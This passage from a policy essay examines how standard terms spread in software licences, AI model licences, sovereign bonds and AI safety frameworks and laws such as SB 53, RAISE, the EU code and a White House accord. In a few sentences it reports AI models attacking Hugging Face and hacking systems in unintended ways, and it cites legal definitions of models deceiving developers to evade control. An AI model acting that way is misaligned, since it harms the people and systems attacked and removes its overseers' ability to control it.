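Even without those provisions, the maintainers saw "at best marginal value over the tested and proven GPLv2". They wanted any new version to be so compelling that every GPL project would switch quickly, because distributors combine many programs into an operating system and need their licences to be compatible. This is the joint switch in the worked example. But the maintainers also thought the new content was worse, so the kernel's refusal is not clear evidence that people will keep a familiar text when a better one is available.

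Switching would have been difficult even if the kernel developers had liked the draft. In a mailing-list post about the dispute, Szmidt (2006) explained that the kernel's licence allowed version 2 only, so a change would need written permission from everyone who had contributed a legally significant amount of code. The Foundation could switch its own programs much more easily because it required contributors to sign over their copyright. Some other projects had released their code under version 2 "or any later version", which let users adopt version 3 without asking anyone. How easily a project could upgrade therefore depended on decisions it had made years earlier.

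Version 3 of the GPL never fully replaced version 2, which still had more views on the Open Source Initiative's website in 2025, 76,000 to 55,000. The AGPL, a related copyleft licence, has had some recent successes. RedMonk reports that the software companies Elastic and Redis, which had left open source for more restrictive terms, returned to it under the AGPL.

### Fewest demands or easiest combination

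Permissive licences make few demands, so programmers can combine the code with almost anything. It is therefore hard to tell whether these licences became popular because they demand little or because the code is easy to combine.

Programmers don't seem to choose licences simply for having the fewest conditions. 0BSD is looser than MIT because it doesn't require users to credit the author, but it had only 21,000 page views in 2025. Apache 2.0 has more conditions than MIT, including one that withdraws patent rights from users who start certain patent lawsuits, yet its share rose to about 30% in 2022. RedMonk links that rise to the licence's popularity with businesses and to a few influential projects that chose it.

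Familiarity and the defaults in programmers' tools explain MIT's lead over 0BSD better than ease of combination does, because code under 0BSD is just as easy to reuse. The software registry npm used to insert a permissive licence called ISC in new packages by default, and ISC is now 31 times more common in RedMonk's data on published packages than on GitHub. Permissive licences probably overtook the GPL partly because they demand little and their code is easy to combine with other code, but habit and defaults did more to decide which permissive licence people chose.

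### AI licences that forbid harmful uses

Some AI developers have tried to add safety terms to this system. Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) let people use and modify a model but forbid certain uses, such as creating malware or spreading disinformation. The licences usually require anyone who releases a modified model to pass on the same restrictions.

Licences with behavioural-use clauses spread quickly at first. According to *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024), their share of licensed models on Hugging Face rose from 1% in September 2022 to 24% in January 2024. Popular models, especially the image generator Stable Diffusion, contributed to the rise. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) found that the share had fallen to 12.1% by May 2025, compared with 61.5% for ordinary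 open-source licences.

The two studies may define the category slightly differently. If they are comparable, the number of models with such terms nearly doubled, from 41,700 to about 79,000, but their share halved because the number of models under ordinary licences grew much faster.

A template spread the same wording across many licences. McDuff and colleagues built an online tool that puts ten mandatory restrictions in every licence and offers fifteen optional ones. People created more than 300 licences with it in 14 months. The researchers also found almost identical language in some of the prominent AI licences they compared.

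DeepSeek helped spread these terms and later joined the retreat from them. It based its first model licence on a RAIL text and required modified models to carry at least the same restrictions. In January 2025 it released its R1 model under the MIT licence instead, explaining that non-standard licences "may increase the cognitive burden on developers", according to a translation in Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek Launches Next-Generation Model on Par with OpenAI-o1 Official Version*. Two months later, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported, it also moved a new release of its V3 model to MIT.

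Google made a similar change in April 2026, when it released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0. The *Gemma Terms of Use* for its earlier open models included a list of prohibited uses, and Apache 2.0 has none. Google praised the licence's "well-understood terms" in its *Gemma 4* announcement (2026).

Both explanations fit Kahan and Klausner's theory, but the companies also had a commercial motive. Developers can choose among many free models, and some will avoid a model that restricts its users. *The AI Community Building the Future?* (2024) found that permissively licensed models had the most activity on Hugging Face, although the developers of popular models may simply prefer permissive licences.

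Restrictions also disappear when other people build on a model. Laufer and colleagues examined 320,065 pairs in which one model derived from another, and found that the licence changed in about 15% of them. Most changes replaced licences that companies had written for their own models, such as Gemma and Llama, with well-known public ones. Some of the new licences were copyleft, so people were not always choosing the least demanding terms. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, followed models into finished software and found that developers removed restrictive terms in 35.5% of these transitions by relicensing under a permissive licence. Some of this may be carelessness, since many people who adapt a model never read its licence closely.

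DeepSeek and Google both gave up terms that were stricter than the common standard in order to adopt it. Pessimists fear that developers will weaken their safety frameworks in the same way. Dropping the stricter terms may have done little harm to safety, however, because criminals are unlikely to obey a copyright licence, and McDuff and colleagues found that tools for detecting violations were "severely lacking".

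### The bond clause that lawyers kept copying

Countries have no bankruptcy court, so when a country cannot repay its foreign bonds, much depends on the terms of the contracts. Many bond contracts contain a "pari passu" clause, under which the debt ranks equally with certain other debts. One investor holding Peruvian debt refused reduced repayment and wanted to be paid in full, and in 2000 a Belgian court let it use this clause to block Peru's payments to other creditors.

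This interpretation threatened every later attempt to reduce a country's debts, because creditors who refused a deal could hold up payments to those who had accepted it. Gulati and Scott found in *The Three and a Half Minute Transaction* (2013) that neither borrowers nor lenders had wanted this interpretation. Yet drafters made almost no attempt to clarify the clause in the vast majority of later contracts.

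Most of the lawyers who drafted these contracts could not give a consistent account of where the clause came from or what it meant, according to a review of the book in Jotwell. The book's title comes from a lawyer quoted in its first chapter, *A Story of Sticky Boilerplate Begins in Brussels*. His firm had bought a computer system that let a junior colleague produce a contract in three and a half minutes. He said nobody could study such details and stay competitive.

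The benefits of shared wording explain only part of this. Clarifying the clause would have cost little and helped both borrowers and lenders. But no single client had much reason to pay for the work, and a lawyer might have worried that a change would make the clause in older bonds look more dangerous.

### How majority voting spread

Bond lawyers changed a more important term much faster. Bonds under New York law used to require every holder's consent before a country could reduce or delay its payments. A collective action clause lets a large majority of holders, often 75%, accept new payment terms for everyone.

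Gelpern and Gulati recount in *Public Symbol in Private Contract* (2006) that few people noticed when Kazakhstan issued a New York bond with a majority voting clause in 1997. When Mexico did the same in February 2003, finance ministers and major newspapers discussed it. Other countries followed, and by the end of that year majority voting had become the norm in New York, though no regulation required it.

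Choi and colleagues studied over 700 bond issues by about 75 countries between 1990 and 2011 to see how the change happened. After Mexico's financial crisis in 1995, less prominent law firms began to experiment with majority voting, but most of the market kept the old terms. Further crises in Asia and Argentina, and pressure from governments, made a change seem likely. The leading firms then stopped defending the old terms and competed to write new ones, and Mexico's version became the standard.

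The timing fits the worked example, because the first users had little influence and the rest moved quickly once they expected others to do so. But Gelpern and Gulati found that few participants privately considered the clause an effective response to financial crises. Participants described their support as partly symbolic and partly political. At the time, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) was promoting a formal bankruptcy procedure for countries, which many lenders opposed, so a voluntary change may have seemed preferable. These participants cared about how the text looked, like the organisations that adopt policies without following them, but a voting rule in a bond binds its holders whatever the drafters' motives.

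The 2003 clauses had a serious gap, because holders of each bond usually voted separately. Suppose a country has two bonds worth $1 billion each and a third worth $200 million, and 75% of holders must agree. An investor can block a deal on the smallest bond by buying just over $50 million of it. If all holders vote together, the same investor needs more than $550 million.

In October 2014 the IMF endorsed clauses that allow a single vote across all of a country's affected bonds. A financial industry body had published model wording for them. According to its *Third Progress Report on Inclusion of Enhanced Contractual Provisions* (2017), the IMF also endorsed a new pari passu clause that explicitly rules out the duty to pay creditors in proportion. Before these endorsements, US courts had applied a reading like the Belgian one to Argentina, and bond lawyers found a New York ruling much harder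 to ignore.

The IMF reported that by July 2015 bonds with the new voting clauses made up 60% of the value issued since the endorsement. Its *Fourth Progress Report on Inclusion of Enhanced Contractual Provisions* (2019) put the figure at about 88% by October 2018 for bonds under New York and English law.

The clauses have also worked in practice. The IMF's *A Stocktaking of the Current International Architecture for Resolving Sovereign Debt* (2025) found very high creditor participation in recent bond restructurings and only one holdout case. But the clauses, though popular, did not automatically spread to neighbouring markets. Uptake has been low in bonds under other countries' laws, and lenders have not adopted similar voting rules for commercial loans.

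Crises gave borrowers and lenders a reason to act in 2003 and 2014. Official support also made it safer for each to assume others would act too, and in 2014 they had an agreed text to copy. Bond lawyers had another advantage over the kernel's developers, because they could put the new clause in the next bond without rewriting old ones or asking earlier investors for permission.

### Safety frameworks do not have to fit together

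Programmers need compatible licences because they combine code from many sources. An AI developer doesn't combine its safety framework with a rival's, so it can adopt a stricter threshold or an outside audit without making its models harder to use with other products.

In the worked example, the companies stay with the old clause because each additional user adds 1 to its value. If each additional user added only 0.2, the old clause would be worth 11.8 to each company, and a company that switched alone would get 14. Any company would switch alone if each additional user added less than about 0.44.

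AI frameworks have some network effects. Outside experts can compare developers more easily if they use the same tests, and Anthropic needs some way to compare safeguards to keep its promise to match its competitors'. But these benefits are much weaker than the need for compatible software licences. For example, they cannot explain why so few developers copied G42's yearly external audit.

Cost is a more likely explanation. Each company in the worked example gains from the better clause once enough others use it, as borrowers and lenders did from clearer bond contracts. A developer that pays for a stronger safeguard may gain little even if every rival adopts it, because most of the people the safeguard protects are not the developer's customers.

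A neglected safeguard might still spread if drafters included it in a template safety framework that developers had another reason to adopt. Something similar happened in the bond market, where lawyers left the pari passu clause alone for more than a decade, then replaced it when the new wording came in a package with voting rules that borrowers already wanted.

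## Whether law raises the floor or fixes it in place

A developer may adopt a safeguard it gains nothing from if the law requires it. California, New York and the European Union have each turned the voluntary safety framework into a legal duty, but they differ widely in how much they let developers decide. These laws may force companies with the weakest policies to promise more than they wanted to, but they may also expose companies with the strongest policies to fines if they break an ambitious promise.

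### Three laws

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires large AI developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects. Several, such as capability thresholds and security for model weights, were already standard in voluntary frameworks. The list also includes outside assessors, safety incidents and the risks of using a model inside the company, none of which is among METR's nine common elements.

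The thresholds must concern catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control. The company still decides how capable a model has to be before stronger safeguards apply.

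The definition excludes information that people can already get in a similar form from a source other than an AI model, so a developer can't excuse its model for providing dangerous information by pointing out that a rival's model provides it too. Unlike DeepSeek's risk tiers, this baseline doesn't rise with rivals' models.

New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to implement, publish and follow a framework, as the law firm Davis Polk explains. The act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

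The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations does so. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The safety chapter of the Act's code of practice explains how to do this. Its signatories write a framework with measurable risk tiers and send a report justifying each model's release to the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for these models. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

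Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with over 10²⁶ operations | Large developers, defined much as in California | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁵ operations |
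| Document | Published framework | Published framework | Framework and model reports for the AI Office |
| Who enforces | Attorney general | Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

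Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports the New York penalty. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.01% of that revenue, and the European maximum is 300 times as much. A company that commits several violations could pay more in New York or California, but only the European fine rises with the company's revenue.

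The American laws do not cover some of the developers with the weakest frameworks. Cohere and Magic, which had two of the three lowest scores in SaferAI's comparison, probably fall below California's revenue threshold. Lawmakers wanted to spare smaller companies, whose models are usually less dangerous, so the law raises the floor only among large developers.

Outsiders may also miss improvements that the European rules produce. The code's signatories give their frameworks to the AI Office but need to publish only a summary, and only if doing so helps manage systemic risk. Mistral, for example, may have given regulators a framework that nobody else has seen.

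### How two American laws came to match

California's lawmakers originally wanted a stricter law. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, dropped protections for contractors who report dangers, and narrowed several kinds of safety incident to those that cause actual harm. They also dropped a requirement that companies publish their assessments of models they use internally. Companies must instead send the state confidential summaries.

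Lawmakers also dropped a requirement for outside audits. According to a California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft, auditors would have checked whether developers followed their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow. The final law requires only that developers describe their approach to using third parties. But at least one change made the law stricter. The earlier draft counted a risk as catastrophic only if it threatened more than 100 people, and the final text lowered that threshold to 50.

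Governor Gavin Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York soon used it that way. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and she signed it that December only after lawmakers agreed to change it. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended law, which she signed the following March, as closely tracking California's in many respects.

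New York's legislators wanted a stricter law than California's and ended up with a similar one, as pessimists about templates would predict. But Hochul might have vetoed the bill if California's text had not been available as an alternative. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter California bill, in 2024. New York also kept some requirements of its own, such as making developers report a safety incident within 72 hours, while California usually gives them 15 days.

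### When a fine rewards a smaller promise

California and New York mainly require a developer to publish its own safety policy and follow it, so a company that promises more has more ways to break the law.

Suppose a developer can promise to test its models every year or every quarter. It thinks it has a 5% chance of breaking the yearly promise and a 30% chance of breaking the quarterly one. It expects the quarterly promise to earn it $1 million in goodwill from customers and recruits. The table applies the maximum fine to every breach and leaves out the cost of the tests.

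| Maximum fine | Expected fine, yearly promise | Expected fine, quarterly promise | Net gain from promising quarterly tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $50,000 | $300,000 | $750,000 |
| $4 million | $200,000 | $1.2 million | $0 |
| $10 million | $500,000 | $3 million | −$1.5 million |

The company makes the stronger promise if the maximum fine is $1 million and the weaker one if it is $10 million, the amount California first considered. But a larger fine would also make the company work harder to keep its promise, so it could increase or reduce safety overall.

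A company can also protect itself with vague wording, since a promise to test "regularly" is hard to break. California's law excuses false statements about compliance if the developer made them reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to follow the framework itself. A company that honestly misread its own rule could still be fined for breaking it. A rule loose enough to allow either reading would be safer for the company.

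Lawmakers can remove this incentive by listing the measures that every developer must take. If the law requires quarterly tests, the company in the example faces the same 30% risk of a fine whatever its framework promises. But the company has no legal reason to test monthly, and the list may go out of date, as many states' energy codes have.

SB 53 contains a few fixed requirements. A large developer must publish a report with each new model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk and how far outsiders took part in them. It must also review its framework every year. The European code lists far more measures, including steps for identifying risks and deciding whether they are acceptable.

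The European code also requires signatories to keep their frameworks at the state of the art, which it treats as going beyond best practice. If one developer proved that monthly testing worked, the AI Office could ask the others why they still tested quarterly. A company that was already testing monthly would welcome this, because its rivals would have to bear the same cost. A company that had not yet developed the method might hesitate to develop it, since success would raise its own obligations, or it might use the method without telling anyone. Regulators would struggle to apply the standard to dangers such as misalignment, for which developers have no agreed measure.

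### What companies wrote for the regulators

Anthropic responded to SB 53 by publishing a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, alongside its voluntary policy. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI models and loss of control.

A company could keep its most ambitious promises beyond a regulator's reach by making them only in a voluntary policy. California's SB 53 requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes under that law. If Anthropic broke a promise that appeared only in its voluntary policy, the state would probably have to rely on the law's narrower ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

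The compliance document also limited how far Anthropic could scale back its commitments. The company removed references to cyberattacks from its voluntary policy in February 2026, but California's definition of catastrophic risk still required it to address at least some cyberattacks in the compliance document, though without setting any particular level of protection.

Anthropic dropped its pause commitment less than two months after SB 53 took effect. Fear of a fine is a poor explanation, because the commitment was in Anthropic's voluntary policy and the company gave other reasons for removing it.

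Microsoft's revised framework names harmful manipulation and loss of control but sets no threshold for either, which fits the idea of cautious drafting better. A lawyer might have written it this way to satisfy the European code without making a promise that Microsoft could break. The company's own explanation, that it is still working on tests, is also plausible.

Zhu's finding that most changes to existing commitments weakened or removed them is also consistent with fear of fines. However, OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, before California passed its law. Researchers could compare how companies above and below California's revenue threshold changed their frameworks before and after January 2026, but the evidence would be weak because so few companies have revised theirs.

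### Accusations under SB 53

In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's safety framework appeared to require. OpenAI denied any violation. Before 2026 this dispute would have been about the company's reputation, but California's attorney general can now ask a court to decide what the framework means.

xAI may face a different problem. SB 53 requires a large developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version within 30 days, along with a justification. Zhu found no published account of what xAI changed in June 2026. If that revision was material and xAI explained it nowhere else, the company broke the rule.

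Only the attorney general can sue for SB 53's penalties, so a class action over the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models relies on a California computer-fraud law. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the plaintiffs cite SB 53 to argue that OpenAI can't defend itself by saying its models acted autonomously. If a court accepted this argument, SB 53 would influence cases well beyond those that seek its fines.

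SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the attack. An incident is critical, and must be reported, if it involves death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm. It is also critical if a model deceives its developer to get around its controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The attack caused no known injuries, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if it fell into this last category. California's yearly summaries, which begin in 2027, could therefore omit the incidents that have most alarmed the public.

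### The White House accord

Meanwhile, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September that sets out four layers of controls (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December the companies agreed on dates for these controls (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By then xAI was part of Musk's company SpaceX.

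| Layer | Deadline | What signatories had before |
|---|---|---|
| Controls that monitor models' abilities and alignment | Roadmap by 31 December 2026, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | All six had published frameworks covering biological or chemical weapons |
| An internal team that checks the controls | 31 December 2026 | Seven of the twelve developers SaferAI scored got zero for internal audit |
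| An external auditor | Hire one by 31 December 2026 | Anthropic had promised an outside review about once a year, while critics were still urging Google DeepMind and Meta to arrange audits |
| An independent board committee | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 | OpenAI's board already had a safety committee |

The accord is weaker on dangers than most of its signatories' own frameworks. None of its four layers includes capability thresholds or a pause commitment. One new demand is that companies ensure their models don't hack or access systems in unintended ways, which several signatories' models had recently done.

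Developers commit to more checking under the accord. Few rivals had copied G42's yearly external audit, but six of the largest developers have now jointly agreed to hire auditors. This resembles the bond market, where official pressure led borrowers to adopt terms together that few had adopted alone.

Mark Zuckerberg drafted the accord, according to reports summarised in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Critics had been pressing his own company, Meta, to arrange audits, so the accord went beyond what Meta already did. But the accord has no penalties, and Meta had refused to sign the European code, which regulators can back with large fines. Microsoft and Amazon did the opposite, signing the European code but not the accord, although Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House lunch where the others agreed to it.

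Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't specify who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality, and one might hire the firm that designed its controls. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the objection is sound. The December dates don't resolve it, because they are deadlines for hiring an auditor, not for finishing the assessment.

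President Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an instruction to companies to press ahead and police themselves. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, views the accord more favourably, as a route to a standard for self-regulation and in many ways a positive step, though one that leaves other questions unanswered.

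State law could give the accord some force. If a signatory wrote the external audit into its California framework, the attorney general could fine it for skipping the audit. The risk of a fine would make the promise more credible, but it would also give a cautious company a reason to leave the audit out of its framework. However, SB 53 requires each framework to describe how the developer incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", so a company may find it awkward to ignore a practice that it and five rivals endorsed at the White House.

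### A standards body and ten principles

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed creating an industry body to test advanced models before release. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traces the idea to a July essay by Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. He proposed a body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers and can fine or expel them.

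Such a body would have the power to punish, unlike the sponsor of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code without sanctions. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers alone cannot change companies' behaviour. Someone also has to set measurement standards, report failed results outside the company and make it fix the problem. Brokers have to belong to their regulator to trade with the public, but an AI developer could leave a voluntary testing body after a bad result.

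The Dumfries House Principles of December 2026 are much less demanding. They grew out of a meeting that King Charles III hosted in Scotland, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit, drafted them. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft. The ten principles call for AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design" and for lasting human control.

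All five of those companies already had frameworks with more specific commitments on severe risks. The principles cover subjects that safety frameworks usually leave out, such as the environment and human dignity, but it is unclear whether the principles bind anyone. A developer could sign them without changing its safeguards, so they are unlikely to raise or lower the floor.

### Whether federal law should override the states

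In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws if they impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order aims to avoid "50 discordant State" standards, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order itself cannot repeal state laws, but Congress could override them, and SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it.

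Supporters of a federal override usually argue that companies would otherwise have to follow many conflicting state laws. Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, told CIO Dive that the more entrenched this patchwork becomes, the harder it will be for Congress to agree on a national framework. Newsom presented SB 53 as a way to protect Californians while pressing the federal government to act.

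New York was the second state to legislate on safety frameworks, and its rewrite copied most of the first state's law. That weakens the argument that companies face a patchwork of state rules on these frameworks. Other states could still choose differently, and companies face many other kinds of state AI law.

OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* bases a different case for national rules on the federal government's classified intelligence, secure computing facilities and experts on biological and nuclear weapons, which private companies can't replicate and states mostly lack. These resources are a good reason for the federal government to test models, but a weaker reason to stop California from requiring an audit or faster incident reporting, because neither needs classified information.

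A June 2026 executive order told a group led by the National Security Agency to design a testing framework under which developers give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, criticises the framework's secrecy. Because states can't read the federal standard, they cannot easily judge whether their own rules duplicate it.

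The effect on developers depends on whether Congress sets a minimum or a maximum for state requirements. Suppose one state requires a safety level of 60 and another requires nothing, and Congress then sets a national standard of 40. If states may exceed it, the first stays at 60 and the second rises to 40; if they may not, both end at 40. The weaker state gains equally either way, so raising the floor doesn't justify capping what states can require. The cap could also reduce safety outside the stricter state, because developers usually train one model for the whole country. Supporters of a cap have to argue that a single set of rules saves enough money or prevents enough confusion to justify that loss.

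SB 53 makes a small compromise. California may let a developer report safety incidents under a federal rule instead of the state's, but only if the federal rule is substantially equivalent or stricter. The developer then has one set of paperwork, and the state's minimum still applies. However, California bars its own cities and counties from regulating how developers manage catastrophic risk, as Alabama does with building codes.

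Three federal proposals would leave stronger state laws in place, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. In September, OpenAI backed a version that, Rubio-Licht reported, would have required developers to embed outside evaluators. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for some unintended harms from their models.

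Anthropic circulated its own milder bill, which Politico published in October. It would have overridden some state laws, and the government could have blocked a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates objected that the bill was weaker than the main one in Congress and that evaluators would not need a licence. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthropic, which had the highest-graded framework, had thus proposed a federal law that might have limited how much stricter state laws could be.

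Trump still opposes federal legislation, and House Speaker Mike Johnson called consensus "elusive" in September, according to Duball. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass by early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a new Congress led by Democrats. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027.
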